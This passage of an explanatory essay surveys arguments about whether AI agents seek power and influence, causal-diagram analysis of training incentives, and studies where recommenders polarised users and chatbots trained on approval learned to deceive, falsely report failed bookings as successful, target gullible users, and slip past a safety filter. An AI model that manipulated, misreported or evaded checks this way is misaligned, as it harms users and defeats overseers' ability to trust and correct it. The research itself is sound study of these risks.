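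His next objection is that counting states gives odd results. One could replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions make entering it optimal. Developers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, the number of states is little evidence of what agents want, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

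The library illustration has the same weakness. Suppose the private copy could have any of ten file names and we count each as a separate outcome. If each outcome's value is drawn separately, the chance that cooperation is better falls from 3/4 to 3/13, or about 23%. This is wrong for an agent that doesn't care about file names. But the original figure of 3/4 also depends on the agent caring about the differences between the three cooperative outcomes. If all it wants is working software, a repaired fault and a redesigned library may be as interchangeable to it as two file names.

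Thorstad's last objection is that we cannot learn how an agent will behave by reassigning its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap those numbers on paper, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more value assignments that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to be a criminal. He thinks even an imperfectly trained superintelligence could similarly learn that letting people shut it down is better than disempowering them.

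This objection seems right about the theorems, but it doesn't make influence unlikely. If training determines an agent's goals, then training that rewards influence can make the agent seek it, even if few of the reassigned reward functions would. The dispute then depends on how developers give agents their goals rather than on how many possible goals would lead an agent to seek influence.

### The biases that survive

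In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that goals are random and still finds less convergence than Bostrom claimed. Like Thorstad, he rejects the inference that an agent is likely to pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. Sharadin (2024) disputes an earlier step in the argument. He examines two accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal and argues that both undermine the frightening conclusions people draw from convergence.

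Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia may care about how she achieves a result as well as the result itself. If she has only one choice to make, between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. So in a one-off choice between influencing someone and leaving them alone, she has no built-in bias towards either.

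When an agent has more than two possible actions or makes a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence.

The bias against chance could push an agent toward or away from influencing people. Getting a supplier to sign a contract makes the future more predictable, but secretly campaigning to discredit a critic may make it less predictable, since the critic, the press and the agent's owner could all react. The bias is also modest. In one example with three actions, Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow proves that each of three actions must have at least a 25% chance of being chosen, so random desires alone could not rule out influence or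 make it almost certain.

Keeping one's desires is more closely connected to influence, because people can retrain AI systems. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, although he has shown a bias towards it only in certain simple decisions. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent could be perfectly rational without caring what its overseers think about retraining it.

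The bias towards later choices explains the figure of 3/4 in the library illustration. When Sia can either take one prize now or wait and choose among the others, she compares that prize with the best of the others, which is usually better. But an option that allows more choices can still be dangerous. Gallow describes a version of Russian roulette in which the safe option ends the game, while pulling the trigger gives Sia a one-in-six chance of death and, if she survives, another choice. If nothing else distinguishes the options, Sia may well pull the trigger.

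An agent could face a similar choice between settling a matter with one honest request and telling a series of lies, each of which might get it switched off. Counting later choices would favour the lies, which is a reason to distrust the count as a guide to what a careful agent would do. The same bias towards having more later choices could also protect people's freedom. Gallow notes that other thinking agents tend to force more decisions, so Sia may have more choices if people make up their own minds than if they obey her.

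Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If asked for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he isn't likely to say either. Tarsney replies, in effect, that power-seeking can be a safety concern without being highly probable. He writes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent tending to seek power would be "more than enough to worry about".

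### How defenders have narrowed the argument

Carlsmith concedes much of this in his February 2025 essay, the source of the example about the employee and the payment system. He writes that some of his earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. His related post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sorts the requirements into an agent's ability to plan, the content of its goals and its overall incentives.

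Carlsmith also identifies a case in which weak convergence is enough. Suppose an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. It would have little reason to fear failure, and if it objected to one method, such as killing people, it could probably find another that it didn't mind. It would then need only a slight preference for having taken over. He thinks the early literature on AI risk concentrated on this case, and that the argument is much harder to make outside it.

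Carlsmith considers it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent agent would have such an advantage if AI progressed very fast. Weaker AI systems would already have changed the world, and developers could use them to improve security and monitor the new agent. Rival companies' systems would be advancing too. He is less hopeful about avoiding a situation in which many AI systems could together disempower people if they chose to. People's safety would then depend partly on the systems' goals and partly on how well people limited the systems' options.

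In a more limited answer to the critics, Tarsney argues only that there is some truth to the idea that agents with different goals would converge on seeking power. He leaves open whether developers can give agents suitable goals. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each has complete power over the toppings. People lose power to an agent mainly when the two want different things and won't give way.

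### Modest influence and an honest agent

The argument that agents would seek modest influence doesn't depend on the strong thesis that Thorstad attacks. In Carlsmith's easy case, success is likely, many methods are available and the agent loses little if it fails. Small acts of influence often share these features. An agent that wants a user to approve its plan can choose which benefit to mention first, how to describe the risks and when to ask. If one wording leads the user to question or reject the plan, the agent can usually revise it. In the library illustration, cooperation is still the better choice in 74% of cases with a cost of 0.01.

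So if an agent plans, and its user's decision affects its goal, we should expect it to try to influence that decision. This doesn't require assuming that its goals are random or that it wants to rule anyone. Thorstad's hope of a monthly salary is a fair comparison, since he presumably does things to please his employer. Most such influence would be harmless or helpful, but it could still matter in total if an agent slanted millions of small decisions in the same direction, even if it never sought lasting control over anyone.

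An agent's other values matter most in the case of manipulation, which falls between an honest request and a bank robbery. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises convergence arguments for relying on a picture of an agent with one overriding goal that determines everything else. Humans have many values that check one another, and the paper argues that language models learn most of their values from human writing. On this view, having many values is part of being intelligent, and a superintelligence would still have many values. But people who value honesty sometimes lie, so learning from human writing doesn't guarantee honesty.

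Suppose an agent dislikes telling a lie as much as it dislikes 0.5 units of effort. Winning the volunteer's cooperation takes 0.1 units of effort if the agent is honest and 0.05 if it lies. If both methods would work, the agent will be honest, because lying is as bad for it as 0.55 units of effort. It still seeks influence in 65% of cases. Now suppose the volunteer would refuse if they knew the facts, so that only a lie would work. An agent with no objection to lying would lie in 70% of cases, and the agent that dislikes lying would do so in about 22%.

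Valuing honesty therefore changes an agent's methods more than its interest in influence. An agent that values honesty will still deceive when the stakes are high enough, unless it treats honesty as a rule that no gain can outweigh. Tarsney accepts that an aversion of this kind would prevent anyone from predicting with certainty that an agent will seek power. But he adds that an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. The same reasoning applies to honesty, so anyone who relies on an agent's honesty needs evidence about that particular agent.

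Even an unbreakable rule against lying would allow manipulation through true statements. The agent could tell the volunteer that its repair had passed 200 tests without mentioning the one test it had decided not to run.

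## How a training objective can reward changing the user

If training shapes what an agent pursues, developers can check the training objective for incentives to influence people before they train anything. One way is to draw a diagram of what the system's decisions affect and see whether any of its reward depends on changing a person.

### Paths that run through a person

A *causal influence diagram* consists of three kinds of node, joined by arrows:

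- A *decision node* is the choice the system makes, such as which posts to show.
- A *chance node* is anything else that can vary, such as a user's opinions.
- A *utility node* is the system's reward, such as clicks.

An arrow runs from a cause to whatever it directly affects. An arrow into the decision node comes from something the system knows when it chooses. A *directed path* is a route through the diagram that follows the direction of the arrows.

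Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to work out what a system has reason to control. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X when it can raise its utility by controlling X. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Both parts of the path are needed because the system must be able to change X, and changing X must be able to affect its utility.

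Their main example is a recommender system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Two paths lead from its decision to its reward:

> posts shown → clicks
>
> posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks

The second path runs through the user's later opinions, so the system can have an incentive to control them. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for instance, that posts that stir up strong emotions could make a user's clicks easier to predict. The system has no incentive to control the user's original opinions, because no post can change what the user thought before seeing it, even if different original opinions might have produced more clicks.

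The formal definition concerns how much utility would change if the decision affected X differently while its other effects stayed the same. Suppose a system can show a user ten political posts or ten posts about other things. The other posts would get 5 clicks. The political posts would get 4 clicks given the user's current opinions, but reading them hardens those opinions and raises the total to 7, so the system chooses the political posts. If it showed the same posts but the user's opinions didn't change, the total would fall from 7 to 4. Three of the clicks therefore depend on changing the user, and without them the system would have chosen the other posts.

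Developers can apply the path criterion without knowing these numbers, because it uses only the arrows. For the same reason, it cannot measure how strong an incentive is, and it gives wrong answers if developers draw the arrows wrongly. It also doesn't distinguish fair influence from manipulation. For the agent trying to get its repair accepted into a code library, the path runs from its message through the volunteer's opinion to the approval, whether the message contains test results or invented praise.

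### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model predicts how many clicks each post would get from the user with their original opinions. The recommender still has a reason to find posts that the user would like, but changing the user's opinions no longer affects its reward. In the illustration, the political posts now score 4 and the other posts 5, so the recommender chooses the other posts.

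The redesign works only if the predictions describe the original user. If developers train the click model on people who have already read a long run of political posts, its predictions will reflect their hardened opinions, and the political posts will score 7 again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks a post would get if the user saw it on its own.

This is an example of a wider problem with variables that act as proxies for others. In another of the paper's examples, a university predicts applicants' grades with a system that has access to their high school but not their race. Race affects which high school applicants attend, so the most accurate predictions still depend on race. A recommender's developers could make a similar mistake by adding return visits to the reward. If people with hardened opinions come back more often, the reward again depends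 on changing opinions, even though opinions do not appear in the objective.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a harder case, in which the posts that most interest a user with their present views might also be the posts that would radicalise them. A system that selected posts using a perfect prediction of the original user's clicks would then still favour those posts, so it would change the user despite having no incentive to do so.

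### A user whose preferences change

The path criterion treats the system as making one decision, but an assistant or a feed may deal with the same person thousands of times, and what that person wants may have changed by the time they judge its later actions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation. At each step, the person is in some *cognitive state*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which scores every action the system could take. The system's action affects both the outside world and the person's next cognitive state.

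In the paper's main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his original state. Bob originally hates the idea of seeing conspiracy theories, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he wants to see them all the time.

| Bob's current state | Score for showing conspiracy theories | Score for doing nothing |
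|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from a companion example in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise. Carroll and colleagues describe the two examples as mathematically identical.

Suppose training adds up the scores that Bob gives at each moment. Reinforcement learning on clicks trains recommenders in roughly this way, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Over *H* steps, always showing conspiracy theories scores −100 once and 100 on each of the remaining *H* − 1 steps, or 100 × (*H* − 2) in total. Doing nothing scores 10 × *H*.

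| Horizon | Always show | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

Once the horizon exceeds two steps, the best strategy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. The result would be the same if doing nothing earned the original Bob any amount from 0 to 33 per step.

A stronger objection from the original Bob would only lengthen the horizon needed for influence to be the best strategy. If he scored the first conspiracy theory at −10,000, influence would still be best at any horizon of 113 steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for settings with two reward functions, no chance events and a change that the system cannot undo. If the system can earn a higher average reward after changing the person than it ever could without changing them, influence is the best strategy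 over a long enough horizon.

A higher total score for Bob as a conspiracy theorist would show that he is better off as one only if a score of 100 means the same thing from both versions of him. Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples shows that this assumption can give odd results. A person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and their changed self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer that the system do nothing. But over three steps, inaction scores 15 in total, while influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system would act against the wishes of both selves simply because the changed one gives higher scores to everything.

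### Whose preferences should count

One alternative is to score everything by the preferences the person had at the start, as Everitt and colleagues' redesign does. This works well if the system learns Bob's preferences while he is in his original state, because it then has no reason to change him. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best strategy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest by chance, its best strategy is to draw him back in, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months may not help, because he will give the same answer as long as the system keeps him in that state.

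Lock-in could also do harm in less dramatic cases. A therapy chatbot that learns at the first session what a client wants might keep encouraging unhealthy thought patterns that the client would otherwise have come to question.

Scoring a system by a user's initial preferences can even reward it for changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system scored by his original ambition would do best to push him into poetry and keep him there, though by then he would want to stop.

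Rewarding an assistant according to the person's final preferences creates the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Training has rewarded the assistant for her eventual satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constant reminders do. So the assistant soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content about it, which would have horrified her at the start.

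Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including these.

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | By the preferences they end up with | Rewards changing Bob even when the horizon is one step |
| Initial | By the preferences they started with | Can lock people in, or push them into a life they come to hate |
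| Natural shifts | By the preferences they would have had without the system | Still pushes the would-be poet into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | By current preferences, but the system must leave the course of those preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | By current preferences, one step ahead | Can reward clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences that the designers choose | Designers must decide which preferences are the right ones |
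| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of the person must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

They found no objective that worked well everywhere. Each one either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be of much use.

Diana's case helps to explain why. She doesn't want the trainer to nudge her when she is tired on her couch, but she is glad of the nudges once she has energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging her and object to what happens to him. An objective that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. To treat them differently, designers have to decide which changes in a person are legitimate, which is a moral judgement they cannot derive from the scores.

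The last objective in the table comes closest to avoiding that judgement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who is stuck deciding whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which is better, but all the possible Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Such agreement is probably rare. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that this objective would often recommend inaction in real situations, since inaction always passes its test.

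Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself. They propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being while limiting two things: the conflict it creates between, say, the person's short-term wants and deeper values, and how dissatisfied the person would be looking back at the end. The second limit would not protect Bob, who by then would approve of everything the system had done, so their proposal also depends on limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs. Their paper is a sketch rather than a working method, and somebody would still have to choose the limits.

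### What the remedies cost

A simpler remedy is to shorten the horizon to two steps or fewer, which removes the system's incentive to change the original Bob.

But a short horizon can also leave out the later losses that influence causes. Suppose honest headlines get 10 clicks every day, while clickbait gets 12 today but only 6 tomorrow because the user trusts the site less. Clickbait gets more clicks over one day but fewer over two, 18 against 20. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may give the system time to benefit from making users addicted. In one of their constructed examples, influence is the best strategy at horizons from 6 to 15 steps but not at shorter or longer ones, so no general rule can identify a safe horizon.

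The horizon may also be longer than it looks. For example, a recommender might choose only the next video, but do so by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same strategy as a system that plans the whole session. Developers who want a short horizon therefore need to check what they train the system to predict, as well as how far ahead it plans.

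Another approach is to let the system plan ahead but penalise it for shifting people's preferences. This requires a baseline, since people's preferences also change for other reasons. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a baseline of "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers have some reason to trust. One candidate is the way a user's preferences would develop if the system chose items at random. They measure the distance from this baseline as

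> total over the items chosen of (engagement under the user's actual preferences − engagement under the baseline preferences)

For example, suppose that after a month with the recommender, a user values each political post at 0.9, but would have valued it at 0.5 after a month of random posts. If the user chooses 20 political posts, the distance is 20 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 8.

Developers could estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before they release it. They would train a model on records of past users, use it to simulate those changes, and compare the result with a baseline. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulations, recommenders that stayed close to the baseline avoided manipulative strategies and still produced engagement.

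The main drawback is that the penalty also applies to harmless changes. A user who develops a lasting love of gardening through good recommendations has moved away from the baseline, just like one who has become obsessed with politics. The method also relies on assumptions about preferences that nobody can observe directly, such as how a user's preferences determine what they click on. If those assumptions are wrong, the simulated users may change in ways that real users would not.

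Farquhar and colleagues generalise the redesign that rewards predicted clicks. They call part of a situation *delicate* if it is hard to say what it ought to be like and a system could easily do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their *path-specific objective* rewards a system only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate the reward, developers simulate what would have happened to the delicate part under some default behaviour, then score the system's action as if that had happened.

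In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the calculation assumes that the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent will take the short path.

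The agent has no incentive to change the user, but it also has no incentive to protect them from change. This makes the method less restrictive than a penalty on change, but also less protective. It is safe only if the delicate part, such as the user's beliefs or preferences, is unlikely to be harmed when nobody is trying to change it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust in this sense, because most people can think critically and are pulled in many directions by others. Users' preferences in a content feed may not be as robust. When the researchers tested the method on a simulated recommender, it slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The drift continued because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

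The method is also hard for developers to use. They need to know which parts of the situation affect which others, and to have some way of observing the delicate part. Over more than one step, they cannot measure the required effects by experiment alone and must rely on a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. Finally, the method can lead to lower reward, as when the ice-cream agent gets 1 instead of 10, and a company that earns money from engagement may not want to accept that loss.

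### An incentive that training may miss

These models all describe the best possible strategy for an objective, but a trained system may not have found that strategy and may not follow it. A path in a diagram means only that an incentive is possible.

Bob's case shows how a system could miss the incentive. Suppose a system normally does nothing but shows a conspiracy theory at random on 5% of steps to learn what works. The first time it does so, it loses 100. On the next step it will usually do nothing, which loses another 100 because Bob now wants more. It has only a 5% chance of showing a second conspiracy theory and gaining 100. Over the two steps, it loses 190 on average, compared with a gain of about 20 for doing nothing twice. A system that learns from a few such trials could easily learn to avoid conspiracy theories and never find out that showing them repeatedly earns more reward.

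A large service is less likely to miss this strategy. If it had a million users like Bob and made the same random choices, about 2,500 of them would see two conspiracy theories in a row in the first two steps alone, giving the system plenty of examples to learn from. In simulations, recommenders trained over long horizons have found such strategies, but Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

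## What systems trained on clicks and approval learn to do

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media feeds have already learned to change their users. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that a feed gets more clicks by sending a chain of posts that makes a user "more susceptible to clicking" on later ones than by showing what already interests the user. According to the New Statesman's report on his Reith Lectures, Russell thinks this change makes people more predictable, so the feed can pick items they are more likely to click on.

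Suppose a reader clicks on 40% of political posts and 40% of sports posts. Any mix of the two gets about 40 clicks per 100 posts. If the reader's habits shift to clicking on 70% of political posts and 10% of sports posts, an even mix still gets about 40 clicks, but a feed that shows only politics gets about 70.

The example shows why such a change would be useful to a feed. Russell also claims, more cautiously, that real feeds have learned to bring it about. He bases this claim on "the mathematical models that we've built" and says that outsiders cannot check it because the companies do not share their records of trillions of user actions a week. Feeds may gain so much from matching people's present tastes that changing those tastes would add little.

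### Simulated feeds

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tests the idea in a small simulation. A simulated feed shows one user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and is rewarded for clicks. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule simplifies findings from studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised.

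The feed could observe only which posts it had shown and which ones the user had clicked. The researchers trained it with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each choice will eventually lead to in each situation. With left-wing users, the trained feed went through three phases:

- For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the clicks revealed the user's leaning.
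- For the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, which got few clicks but hardened the user's views.
- For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often.

The feed did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrist users, whom the posts could not polarise, got posts that matched their existing tastes. It also used the three phases on new users whose tastes differed from any in its training.

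This can increase total clicks. For example, if eight right-wing posts were enough to bring the strong-left user to the 75% limit, showing those eight and then 22 left-wing posts would get about 17 clicks on average (0.8 + 16.5), compared with 12 from showing 30 left-wing posts from the start.

In the actual simulation, however, a much cruder rule earned a similar reward. It picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy when a safer one earned about as much. The similar rewards also suggest that systematic polarisation added little, although the crude rule showed some opposing posts by chance and so benefited from the same effect.

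This feed had no representation of anyone's opinions, only estimates of the reward that followed different sequences of posts and clicks. Training led it to influence people without needing to form a plan. But the influence was more than a side effect, since training would not have led the feed to show left-wing users so many right-wing posts if the posts had not changed those users.

The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues tests predictability more directly. It represents a user's preferences as a direction on a dial. Users near two points on the dial choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also drift towards preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy.

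| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same items by users' original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender moved users towards one spot on the dial, where they engaged more with items they would originally have found worthless. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The short-horizon recommender also moved users towards that spot, though less strongly and without any incentive to do so.

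Both simulations assume that a system can increase its reward by influencing people. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote polarisation into the rules of their simulation. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to influence users, which would not be true of every real setting. The results show that a learning system can find a way of changing people that increases its reward, if one exists and the system gets enough practice.

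No published study appears to have shown a deployed recommender learning to change its users' preferences. To show this, researchers would have to randomly assign users to a feed trained over a long horizon or to one trained only on the next click, then track their preferences for months. They would also need evidence that the first feed chose certain posts because those posts would later change users' preferences. A drift towards extreme views would not be enough, because feeds and people affect each other in many ways. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* notes that US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. A feed can therefore help to make politics less civil without having learned to change its users.

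### Steering real people in laboratory games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a trained system could steer real people. They recorded people playing simple games and trained a neural network to predict the players' moves. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer the first. After this training, the adversary played against new human participants.

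In one game, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, hoping for a smiley face worth one cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay out. It aimed to make people prefer one of the squares, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, where one might have expected 50% from equal rewards. The adversary did this mainly by assigning rewards to the other square when it predicted that the participant would not choose it, so people rarely saw those rewards.

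In another game, participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only choose the order of the shapes, and it had no information about the individual player. Participants made 11.7 errors on average over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third game was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously in the early rounds, cut its repayments once people had come to trust it, and returned nothing in the last round. An adversary trained to equalise the two players' earnings narrowed the gap between them.

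These adversaries influenced people because the researchers rewarded them for it, so the experiments are evidence about whether influence works. They don't show whether a system with another goal would turn to it. They also involved only a few cents and choices that nobody had strong feelings about. Still, the adversary in the first game changed people's choices substantially just by timing their rewards, without lying or offering an argument.

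### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

A chatbot can influence people in many more ways than by timing a reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what chatbots learn when their reward is a thumbs-up from the user. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already given safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot to give more replies like those with a thumbs-up and fewer like those with a thumbs-down, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

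They built four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, or put the user off the trip |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
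| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking about a political issue | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but it behaved badly in some about action advice and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

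The four settings reward different things. In the political conversations, the chatbot could earn approval by echoing an opinion the user already held, without changing anyone. Action advice is the clearest case of a reward that depends on changing a person. If the simulated user decided to do the harmful thing, they had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot earned more by getting people to act. Williams and colleagues accept that this set-up is unrealistic, since harmful choices don't reliably make people happy.

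### Targeting two users in a hundred

Most people who tell a chatbot that they want to take drugs again would probably not reward it for agreeing. The researchers therefore divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Users in the first group had background notes hinting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. Users in the second group were described as independent, and they rewarded sound advice.

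Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage them to do harmful things, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the notes didn't describe these users as gullible, so it needed only some cue that distinguished them.

If 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 users reward encouragement and the rest reward sound advice, always giving sound advice pleases 980 users and always encouraging them pleases 20. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can give each what it rewards and please all 1,000. The extra reward is small, but training will teach the chatbot to do this unless something counteracts it.

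This sort of targeting is hard to detect because a tester who doesn't resemble one of the vulnerable users will see only the good behaviour. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original model. For the chatbot trained with 2% gullible users, there was no difference.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it answered. In this reasoning, it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while proposing to deceive them for their own benefit. In rare cases, it stated a harmful motive openly. These notes may not show that the chatbot planned to manipulate people, because a language model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. The researchers suspect that training had taught the model to justify whatever had earned reward. It is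 safer to conclude only that training shaped the chatbot into manipulating people. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the behaviour did not get noticeably worse, so the experiment provides no evidence of long campaigns of influence.

### Remedies that backfired

The researchers tried adding ordinary safety training throughout the process. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, the chatbot remained nearly as harmful in the therapy setting. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on them would have been falsely reassured.

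The researchers also used a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best.

In the booking setting, filtering led the chatbot to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, which the filter could detect, and to learn the subtler tactic of steering users away from booking at all. For example, it might ask whether someone really wants to visit New York in such bad weather, a question the filter wouldn't flag. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through.

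### Competing for customers, voters and readers

The simulated users in those experiments were designed to reward harmful replies, whereas *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used simulated audiences with no such instruction. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages and chose one. The researchers then trained each model on its winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments on the messages.

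"Moloch's Bargain" reports that when language models were trained to win over simulated audiences, a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more election disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation on social media. The models did this even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

A gain of 6.3% means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the original model. The increases in deception are relative changes, mostly from low starting rates. The headline pairs of figures for sales and elections combine results from different training runs. The table keeps each run's results together.

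| Task and model | Training | Contests won | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Winning messages | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Messages and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | Winning messages | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | Messages and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | Messages and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
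| Social media, Llama | Messages and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

El and Zou found that false claims or other bad behaviour, such as encouraging unsafe acts, increased in 18 of their 20 comparisons. But Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competition for an audience does not always reward falsehood.

Many of the errors were small. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the news story had said at least 78.

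Deception also explains little of the success in sales. In the run with comments, training added misrepresentation to about one pitch in 300, far too few to explain winning six more contests in every 100. Most of the gain must have come from other changes that training on audience preferences made to the writing, with false claims as a by-product. Nothing in the results suggests that the models set out to deceive.

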